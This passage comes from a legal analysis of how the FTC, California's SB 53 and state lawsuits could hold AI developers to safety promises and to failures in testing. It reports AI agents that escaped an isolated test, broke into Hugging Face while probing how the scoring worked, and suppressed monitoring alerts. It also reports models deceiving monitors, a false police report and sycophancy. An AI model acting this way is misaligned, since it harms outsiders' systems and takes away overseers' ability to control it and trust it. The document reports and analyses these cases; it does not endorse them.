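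Mufarrige gives another reason to doubt that the FTC would presume materiality. He argues that privacy often matters less to buyers than price or function, so claims about it may be less likely to be material. Many people probably think even less about catastrophic risk when they choose a chatbot. But Mufarrige makes an exception for products whose sellers advertise privacy as a core attribute, and the same exception could apply to a developer that presents itself as the safer choice.

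He also describes a case that supports the other side. The FTC alleged that Pornhub's operators had deceived users about their efforts to crack down on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual content. The victims needed those efforts most, and they may not have used the site. The FTC was evidently willing to argue that users care about promises that protect other people. The case is therefore a closer precedent for a safety framework than Workado, whose false figure mainly hurt its own customers.

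Forecasts and opinions receive more protection than promises. A developer that says it is "committed to safety" has claimed almost nothing that anyone could check. If it says "we believe this model would not help a beginner make a pathogen", it has given an opinion, which can be honest even if it turns out to be wrong. But under the FTC's policy statement, an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold it, misrepresents the basis for it, or implies facts that are untrue. The developer would be vulnerable to a deception claim if its own biologists had just reported the opposite. It might also be vulnerable if it had never tested the model, since readers would reasonably assume that it had.

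A company can also withdraw a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. New customers could read the new policy, so the old pledge was unlikely to mislead them. Existing customers have a better argument that they were misled, because some may have chosen Anthropic partly for the pledge.

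The FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold a children's reading course, is a precedent for holding a company to terms it has changed. The FTC accused Gateway of unfairly applying a revised privacy policy to data it had collected under the old one. Gateway still held that data after changing its terms. A subscriber to Anthropic's model, by contrast, could simply leave, though a business locked into a long contract might find that harder. Anthropic would have been in a much weaker position if it had dropped the pledge privately and left the old policy online. People who never bought anything from Anthropic, but relied on the pledge because they feared an AI disaster, have no obvious complaint under Section 5.

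### California's law and GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 avoids several of these difficulties. The 2025 law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks.

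| | Deception under Section 5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a purchase | The claim must be likely to affect consumers' choices or conduct | No purchase or customer needed |
| Broken promise | A violation only if it misleads consumers | Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation for a large developer |
| Honest mistake | Generally no defence | No false-statement violation if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith |
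| First violation | Usually an order, sometimes with refunds | A penalty of up to $1 million |
| Who can bring the case | The FTC | California's attorney general |

Under SB 53, the invented promise about hacking would be much easier to enforce. The attorney general would not have to find a hospital that had relied on it, and deleting the promise later would not excuse an earlier breach.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, tried to use the law within weeks. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework. Midas alleged that this rating should have triggered special safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Fortune, 2026). Midas said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in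 place before release.

OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to Fortune, OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model.

On OpenAI's reading of the framework, the company complied if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that kind of autonomy, so the dispute is partly about testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A model could do such tasks for a user and still fall short of the framework's standard for autonomy, but a regulator would want to know how OpenAI distinguished between the two abilities.

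In a Section 5 case, OpenAI could be responsible for Midas's interpretation of the ambiguous wording if that interpretation was reasonable and reached customers. Under SB 53, the same ambiguity could help OpenAI defend a statement that it had complied, as long as its own reading was reasonable and held in good faith. That defence covers only false statements, so OpenAI would still have to show that it had followed the framework. The clarification is also weaker evidence of what the framework meant beforehand because it was published alongside the model.

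No public enforcement action appears to have followed. Midas cannot bring the case itself, because SB 53 gives that power only to the attorney general. Its position is much like CAIDP's in 2023, except that Midas can cite a specific promise and a law written to enforce such promises.

### Would enforcement make developers say less?

Punishing developers for what they publish could lead them to publish less. A lawyer for the developer in the invented example could replace "we will not release" with "we will consider whether to release", a promise that would be almost impossible to break. The lawyer might also remove test results from the system card and advise against announcing that a model had escaped its controls during a test, because the announcement would cast doubt on earlier claims about those controls.

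System cards already vary widely in length. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic published a 212-page system card for Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI offered far fewer words and benchmarks, according to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Nothing suggests that fear of lawsuits explains the difference. But the longer document gives an enforcer more statements to check, and it would be bad if Anthropic faced more legal risk simply because it explained more.

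The objection is weaker for admissions than for promises. A developer that accurately reports "our safeguards failed in 30% of tests" has not deceived anyone. Deception law punishes developers for claiming that their safeguards are better than they are. An admission may still be used against the company. Evolv's statement that its scanners would miss some knives became part of the case against it, and an injured person could use a system card to show that a developer knew of a danger. A promise carries a different risk, because a company can make it sincerely and break it two years later under pressure from competitors. Deception law therefore gives developers more reason to make their promises vague than to hide bad test results.

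Supporters of enforcement can reply that lawmakers should not let developers stay silent. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. They must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and publish their reasons for any material change to the framework within 30 days of making it. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also lowers the risk of being candid. Even the FTC may make some kinds of silence legally riskier. Its proposed policy statement of July 2026 treats undisclosed steering of an AI system's outputs as potentially deceptive, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*.

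This works well for developers who would otherwise publish nothing, but only partly for those who would publish something vague. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds but doesn't specify where to set them or how precisely to define them. OpenAI's framework was public, yet its meaning was still open to dispute when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. A legislature could require more precise terms, or borrow from the Workado order and make developers publish their evidence beside each safety claim. Either would make it harder to be vague, though publishing detailed evidence about weapons or hacking could also help attackers.

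The reply is weakest on incident reports. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to make the reports public. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If a model broke into another company's network and nobody was hurt, its developer might have no duty under SB 53 to report it. The developer would then have to weigh the value of being open against the risk of an investigation.

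## Can the FTC treat an AI agent's break-in as an unfair practice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets that developers share. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser. If OpenAI misled customers about how carefully it ran such tests, the FTC could bring a deception case. To act against the break-in itself, the FTC would have to show that the way OpenAI ran the test was an unfair practice.

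### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to isolate them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, investigated afterwards. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

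The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI has since admitted that it was not monitoring its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes safeguards while it experiments with its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though "losing control" could mean anything from a stray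 web request to another attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

### The investigation so far

The Indian Express, citing an unnamed person who knew of the inquiry, reports that the FTC took early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* cites an unnamed senior FTC official who said that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, already had concerns about the companies and that the attack made the matter more urgent.

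An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September, after the New York Post broke the story, but declined to say more, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The senior official told Reuters that the investigation covered the whole industry and the FTC planned to demand information from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

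The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). According to an unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, the demands are for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and each runs to more than 50 pages, compared with 20 for the one OpenAI received in 2023. The marketing material could support a deception case, while an unfairness case would depend on the documents about incidents and safeguards.

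On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Infobae, a spokesperson confirmed the demand and said people at other AI companies had received similar ones, but would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. On the same day Anthropic published its application to list on the stock market. It warned in the filing that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

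The FTC has not announced that either company broke the law. Infobae reports that the agency had announced no formal action by 4 November. None appears to have followed by early December.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists METR among those under investigation, although METR doesn't sell a chatbot. METR is more likely to be a witness than a defendant, because the FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may hold relevant evidence and has limited power over non-profits such as METR. OpenAI and Anthropic both used METR to analyse incidents involving their agents, so the FTC could compare each company's account of an incident with METR's findings.

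### Who was hurt, and could they have avoided it?

An unfairness case requires actual or likely injury to consumers. Hugging Face is a business, but that does not necessarily rule out a case, because the FTC told the Senate in *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that it counts small businesses among the consumers it protects. The people who keep files and accounts on Hugging Face are easier to describe as consumers, although perhaps few of them have dealt with OpenAI.

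Courts have accepted unfairness cases on behalf of people who were not the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against a website that let users create cheques without properly verifying who controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on the accounts of people who had never signed up with Neovi, many of whom could not have known about the cheques until the money was gone.

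Injury is harder to establish. If the agents read users' private files or passwords, the FTC could point to the combined cost of replacing the passwords and the risk that someone else would use them. But if the agents only looked for information about the test, and Hugging Face paid for the whole clean-up, the FTC could point only to one company's expenses. It could argue instead that OpenAI's way of testing was *likely* to injure consumers even if this attack did not. The 80 losses of control would support that argument if the FTC could show how many of them reached outsiders' computers.

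An intrusion into a bank would fit the test more easily. In November, Arizona opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies after rogue agents apparently entered banks, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI*. If an agent moved money out of someone's account, the FTC would know who the consumer was and how much they had lost.

Consumers could hardly have avoided the harm in July. Hugging Face's users did not know about OpenAI's test and could not opt out of it. OpenAI might reply that Hugging Face should have secured its systems better, but the legal standard is whether consumers themselves could reasonably have avoided the harm. California also alleges that OpenAI's models can find previously unknown flaws in computer networks. If the agents used such flaws here, even a careful company would have had no existing fix to apply.

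The FTC must then weigh the injury against the benefits. OpenAI could argue that testing for hacking ability shows how dangerous a model is before anyone can buy it, and that defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws. Both benefits are real, but OpenAI could have had them with tighter isolation and better monitoring. Leaving those out mostly saved it money and time.

Suppose, for illustration, that round-the-clock monitoring of a test costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%. If a break-in would cost outsiders $100 million, the monitoring prevents an expected loss of $4 million, so leaving it out is hard to justify. If a break-in would cost them only $10 million, the expected saving falls to $400,000 and OpenAI has the better argument. The FTC faulted the Rytr complaint for leaving out benefits, so it would presumably want to make this comparison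 carefully.

### When agents enter government systems

OpenAI also disclosed in September that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the models saw only public information and did not reach private accounts or compromise any system (Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes such incidents as hacks of government websites.

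If OpenAI's account is accurate, an unfairness case would almost certainly fail, because the Census Bureau isn't a consumer and reading a public page injures nobody. Even if the agents had overloaded the site and taxpayers had paid to repair it, the FTC would struggle to describe that cost as an injury to consumers. The Department of Justice would be the more natural enforcer, because US computer-crime law covers unauthorised access to government machines. But prosecutors generally have to prove intent, which is difficult when nobody at the company chose the target.

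Anthropic has disclosed an incident with a more obvious risk to the public. In July, one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder (UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*). The police lost time, which again isn't a consumer injury. But a false report could send armed officers to the home of someone who could be hurt without having bought or used anything.

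In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed or attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. A government ran the databases, but patients would suffer if their records got out. Section 5 can cover foreign commerce when important conduct takes place in the United States, so the patients' nationality might not prevent a case. The FTC could say that exposing a medical record is itself a substantial injury, as it did in its case against the laboratory LabMD.

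The administration has also acted without waiting for the FTC. In October, Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, responded to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Curi reports that the force announced an industry-wide mandate requiring companies to notify it of incidents immediately and fix them.

### Careless security as an unfair practice

The FTC already treats poor security as a potentially unfair practice. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times. The FTC alleged that the hackers stole details of more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. According to the agency, Wyndham had stored card numbers as readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls where it needed them.

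In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), Wyndham argued that Congress had not given the FTC power over cybersecurity, and that a company cannot be treating its customers unfairly if it was itself a victim of the criminals. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments and held that a company can be responsible for harm it should have foreseen, even if someone else causes the harm more directly. Wyndham also warned that the FTC could go on to sue supermarkets for failing to clean up banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers slipped should hardly expect immunity. Wyndham settled that December, so the court never decided whether its security was unfair.

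OpenAI is in a worse position than Wyndham in one respect, because its own agents did the breaking in. But it is better off in that Hugging Face's users had entrusted nothing to it, whereas Wyndham's guests had given the hotel their card details and relied on it to protect them. *Neovi* helps the FTC on this point, but no court appears to have combined the two precedents in a case about an AI agent.

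OpenAI could also argue that it had no fair warning. It called the breakout "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The Wyndham court was unsympathetic to this kind of argument, partly because Wyndham had already suffered two attacks before the third. By the same reasoning, the FTC would have a stronger case over an escape after July, because OpenAI knew by then what its agents could do.

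Ferguson has a simpler view of who is responsible. At an event in September, he objected to the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool (The Indian Express). He also said that reviews of the logs showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own (Infobae).

This is useful because it stops a company from blaming its software, but it doesn't fit the July attack very well. Nobody seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them a goal, and they found a harmful way to pursue it. The lack of an instruction to attack may not matter to an FTC case, because a practice can be unfair without any intent to harm. OpenAI could be responsible either for directing the agents or for failing to contain them.

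Comparing a model to a tool could cause more trouble once the model is on sale. If a customer asks an agent to find cheap flights and it breaks into an airline's booking system, under Ferguson's reasoning the customer could be to blame for giving the instruction. The airline would probably get more compensation from the developer, who had the money and the means to prevent the break-in.

### Writing an order that a court can enforce

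LabMD tested samples for cancer and other diseases. Someone had installed a file-sharing program on one of its computers, exposing a file with information about 9,300 patients. The FTC found this unfair and ordered the company to run a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair. But they objected that the FTC had told LabMD to overhaul its security without telling it to do, or stop doing, anything specific. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, a judge would have had no clear standard for deciding whether it had.

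An order telling OpenAI to "take reasonable care when testing agents" would have the same defect. The FTC would do better with something like this:

- do not run hacking tests on a machine that can reach the public internet
- have a person on duty who can stop every agent within five minutes
- keep the agents' messages for a year and let an outside assessor read them
- tell any outside company within 24 hours if an agent enters its systems

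A judge could check compliance with each of these terms, but specific terms go out of date. Five minutes may be quick enough for one generation of agents and far too slow for the next, and the FTC would then have to reopen the order or persuade OpenAI to accept a change.

The LabMD judges had also questioned the FTC's reading of "likely" in 2016, when they put the order on hold during the appeal. The FTC had argued that an improbable harm could be "likely" if it was severe enough, and the court thought this reading was too broad. The ruling was preliminary, but a company could cite it against any order based on a small chance of a very large cyberattack.

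### Money and court orders

Most FTC cases against large companies end in a consent order, which the company accepts without admitting wrongdoing. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants to limit these orders. At a hearing in April, he complained that companies settle to avoid a damaging public fight and that the resulting orders "read more like legislation" (Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*).

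The FTC can also ask a federal court for an injunction. The agency told the Senate that a judge had recently halted an alleged debt-relief scam while the case continued. But this power covers only a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an FTC case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma because the conduct had ended years earlier. The July attack lasted less than three days, so the FTC would need evidence that OpenAI was still testing agents carelessly or was about to do so again.

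Getting money back for consumers is harder. For about 40 years the FTC relied mainly on Section 13(b) of its statute to win refunds in fraud cases. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section doesn't authorise them. Senator Maria Cantwell said at the April hearing that the agency had returned more than $11 billion to consumers between 2016 and 2020, but only $2 billion since the ruling. Ferguson said at the same hearing that it had returned more than $3.2 billion in one year, so the two must have been counting different payments.

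The FTC can still seek compensation by a slower route. It must first win an order through its own administrative process, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A badly supervised test may not have been either. Refunds would also do little for Hugging Face's users, who had not paid OpenAI for the test that harmed them.

The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Cantwell gave the example of the dating services Match and OkCupid, which the FTC accused of deceiving users and violating their privacy. They settled without paying penalties or restitution, and the order only barred them from deceiving people in future. OpenAI could expect something similar after a first case over a break-in, though a second break-in that violated the order could be expensive.

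### Could the FTC stop a release or a training run?

CAIDP asked the FTC in 2023 to halt further commercial deployment of GPT, and nothing in Section 5 rules out such an order. The agency has kept companies from using a technology before. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use the technology for security in its shops for five years. However, a company may agree to more in a settlement than a judge would impose.

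To block a release against a developer's wishes, the FTC would have to convince a judge that selling the model was about to violate the law. It would need specific evidence, such as tests in which the finished product attacked strangers' computers during ordinary tasks. A general fear that the model was too powerful would not be enough, because speculative harm does not count. The judge would also consider what customers would lose if the release were blocked.

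A training run has no customers, but OpenAI is training models to sell, so the work affects commerce, and the July attack hurt outsiders before there was a product. The more serious limit is that an FTC order must be reasonably connected to the violation. After a break-in, the FTC could plausibly seek to stop OpenAI from training or testing agents with internet access until the company had put specific controls in place. The FTC would have much more trouble stopping a run that was properly sealed off, or one whose only fault was that it might produce a more capable model. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of halt.

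Other parts of the government can move faster than the FTC. Without having to show that a consumer had been hurt, the administration issued an export-control order in June 2026 that barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its most advanced models. Anthropic then disabled the models altogether, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Leaders Are Reportedly in Washington, D.C*.

### Does the FTC have the staff and the independence?

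Ferguson told senators in April that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". He did commit to using the agency's existing powers against deceptive AI claims and fraud that AI makes easier (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). An agent's break-in is neither, so the current investigation goes further than the plan he described to senators.

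It is also a demanding job for an agency that calls itself small. In May 2025 Ferguson told a House committee that he expected to cut its staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100, and those people also handle mergers, robocalls and ticket touts. To judge the July attack for themselves, the staff would have to read through tens of thousands of messages between agents and decide which safeguards would have stopped the agents. The FTC can hire experts and learn from METR, but the companies will know their own systems better and may not be forthcoming. California says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. Ferguson warned in June that a company that ignores an FTC subpoena may still face a lawsuit if the agency has enough evidence (Vasant (2026), in *US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*), but that threat is weaker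 when the evidence is in the documents the company withholds.

The doubts about the FTC's independence are more serious. Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and only two of its five seats are now filled, both by Republicans. In November he nominated Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer-protection work, for a third seat. The administration is trying to confirm its nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026).

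Ferguson told the April hearing that White House officials had not asked him to take up or drop any case. He acknowledged discussing policy with White House advisers and declined to comment on any conversations with Trump. He now co-chairs a presidential task force on AI while his agency investigates the companies.

Political pressure could make the FTC more lenient or more aggressive. Trump has called fears about AI a hoax and wants American companies to dominate the technology, which favors leniency. But Anthropic has clashed with his administration, and the company told investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC has confirmed that it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives but has not said whether it demanded the same from OpenAI's. That difference may not be political, since the agency rarely discusses open investigations.

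A commission with members from both parties would make favouritism easier to detect. When Holyoak, then in the minority, disagreed with part of the Evolv settlement in 2024, she published her reasons. If the FTC now dropped its case against one company and pursued another for similar conduct, no commissioner from the other party would be there to object in public.

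## What do the state lawsuits against OpenAI ask courts to order?

State attorneys general can sue an AI company without the FTC's agreement. Between June and November 2026, at least 12 of them sued OpenAI under their own states' laws. Most of these lawsuits concern ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, but some states also asked courts to limit how OpenAI develops new models.

### From letters to lawsuits

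The states began by sending letters on 25 August 2025, when 44 attorneys general warned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites the example of internal documents in which Meta allowed its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". Meta said it had since removed that language.

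On 5 September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware sent OpenAI their own letter, after a family and a newspaper had linked ChatGPT to three deaths. These two had extra leverage because they were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan. They wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" (Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025)). A mission to benefit humanity covers people who never use ChatGPT, so charity law may cover some risks that consumer law does not.

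The FTC started with a study. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and what they did to limit that harm. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand this information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The answers can support a later case, but the study does not require the companies to change their products.

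On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Florida is asking the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT, which is already on sale, as safe and from collecting children's data without their parents' consent, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, had threatened AI developers with civil and criminal liability in December 2025 (Kansas Attorney General's *Kobach Confronts Big Tech's AI Companion Chatbots* (2025)).

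The July attack on Hugging Face gave the states a different reason to worry about OpenAI. In August, Iowa led 15 states in demanding answers about how the company had supervised its experimental model (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). This concern is probably one reason that lawsuits about children also include a demand about self-improving AI.

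### What the states allege

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Texas, California and Oregon followed within five weeks.

| State | Filed in 2026 | Main claims | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, profits and changes to ChatGPT |
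| Eight states | 14 October | Violations of consumer-protection law and public nuisance | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages and profits made from young users who were harmed |
| Texas | 23 October | Deceptive trade practices | An injunction and penalties |
| California | 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changes to how OpenAI tests models, profits and $2,500 per violation |
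| Oregon | 17 November | Endangering children and lying to parents | $2.035 billion |

The figures for Florida come from PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and the figures for the eight states come from Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes California's requests, and Duncan's *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) describes Oregon's requests.

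The eight states make similar allegations. They say OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and keep using it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. Arizona sued under its Consumer Fraud Act and accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic". It also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and keep this from their parents (Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*).

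Some of the safety statements in these cases are much easier to check than others. Florida opens its complaint with a line from OpenAI's page on parental controls, "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States. OpenAI could have had safety in mind and still built something dangerous, so this line alone proves little. Arizona can use a more specific statement, ChatGPT's 13+ rating in Apple's app store, which indicates to parents that sexual content, violence and medical information are infrequent. Arizona could test that by opening accounts as 13-year-olds and counting how often such content appears.

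OpenAI replied that it had built parental controls, break reminders and other protections for teenagers, and that no system is perfect. It also said that teenagers spend on average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. That average does not rebut the states' main allegation, because the states are worried about teenagers who use ChatGPT far more than average. If 99 teenagers use it for 10 minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

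The protections are a better reply because they could persuade a judge that OpenAI has already fixed part of the problem. But many of them came after the harm the states describe. The states also rely partly on private lawsuits by bereaved families, which courts have yet to decide.

### California's case about testing

California's lawsuit concerns models that OpenAI had not released. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned of the July attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. This deception claim is much stronger than Florida's because OpenAI's logs should record who was watching the agents and when.

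California also points to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). If OpenAI continued to promise constant oversight after learning this, the promise would be harder to defend.

The second claim is public nuisance, which traditionally covers harms to a whole community, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. The FTC's unfairness test involves similar weighing, but the nuisance claim does not require California to find an injured consumer. The state can count possible harm to a hospital, a government office or anyone else whose computers OpenAI's agents might attack.

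The penalties depend heavily on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If a million Californians saw a misleading safety claim and each counted as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

### The demand about self-improving models

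Some of the October lawsuits ask for more than changes to ChatGPT. Geo News reports a demand that OpenAI not develop models that can improve themselves "unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values". Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) gives the condition as "unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated". Both outlets paraphrase the demand, and neither names the states that made it. Local reports on the Arizona and Idaho lawsuits do not mention the demand.

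The difference between the two versions could determine what OpenAI is allowed to build. A requirement to "ensure" alignment would be close to a ban, because OpenAI would need to guarantee how a model will behave, which no developer can currently do. A requirement to "demonstrate" alignment would be more like the approval process for a new medicine, because OpenAI would need to produce enough evidence to satisfy a judge.

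"Self-improving" is also unclear. California's complaint describes recursive self-improvement as AI models building the next generation of models. That could include anything from a model fixing a bug, at an engineer's request, in the code that trains its successor to a group of models designing, training and testing the successor with nobody checking their work. An order that covered the bug fix would disrupt ordinary programming at OpenAI. But if the order covered only fully automatic development, OpenAI could easily get around it by having an employee approve each step without understanding it.

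#### Which violation would justify it?

Deception is a poor basis for stopping OpenAI from developing a self-improving model. If Iowa proves that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe for teenagers when it knew otherwise, a judge could ban the claim and perhaps make OpenAI correct it. Stopping the model's development would not help the parents who had believed the claim.

Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states cite the hacking incidents as evidence of poor risk management. Relying on those incidents may give the states a better argument, but they would still need to connect them to self-improvement. Evidence that agents had rewritten the software meant to monitor them, for example, would help. An agent that broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored was not improving itself, so this demand might not have prevented the July attack.

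Public nuisance is the closest fit because it protects the whole community and lets a judge order a company to remove a danger, but state courts disagree about what it covers. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

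Both companies' products had already hurt people. A judge can act before anyone is hurt, for instance by stopping a factory from storing explosives beside a school, but the danger of explosives is well understood. Experts disagree about whether a self-improving model would escape human control and how soon anyone could build one. The states could quote OpenAI, which called the July attack evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). That statement supports an order about supervising agents much more than one about self-improvement.

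#### How could a judge tell whether OpenAI had complied?

An order written in terms of "human values" would be too vague to enforce, like the FTC's order against LabMD. A judge would have almost nothing to measure, because people disagree about abortion, free speech and when to obey the law. A model could also share most people's values on all three and still hide its mistakes.

Testing can help, but it cannot provide the guarantee that "ensure" implies. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time under the same conditions. That would allow up to about 3,000 failures in a million tasks. A model that recognises a test might also behave well only during the test. California alleges that OpenAI's models have tried to deceive their monitors, and cites OpenAI's research finding that models become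 harder to supervise as they become more capable.

The states could ask for an order with terms like these:

- an employee must approve every change that a model proposes to the training or monitoring of its successor
- OpenAI must keep a record of those changes that no model can alter
- an outside team must test each successor for attempts to disable monitoring before any model uses it to build another
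- if the team finds such an attempt, OpenAI must stop and tell the attorney general within 24 hours

A judge could enforce all of these terms. They would make it much harder for a dangerous model to train its successor unnoticed, though meeting them would not prove that a model was aligned with human values.

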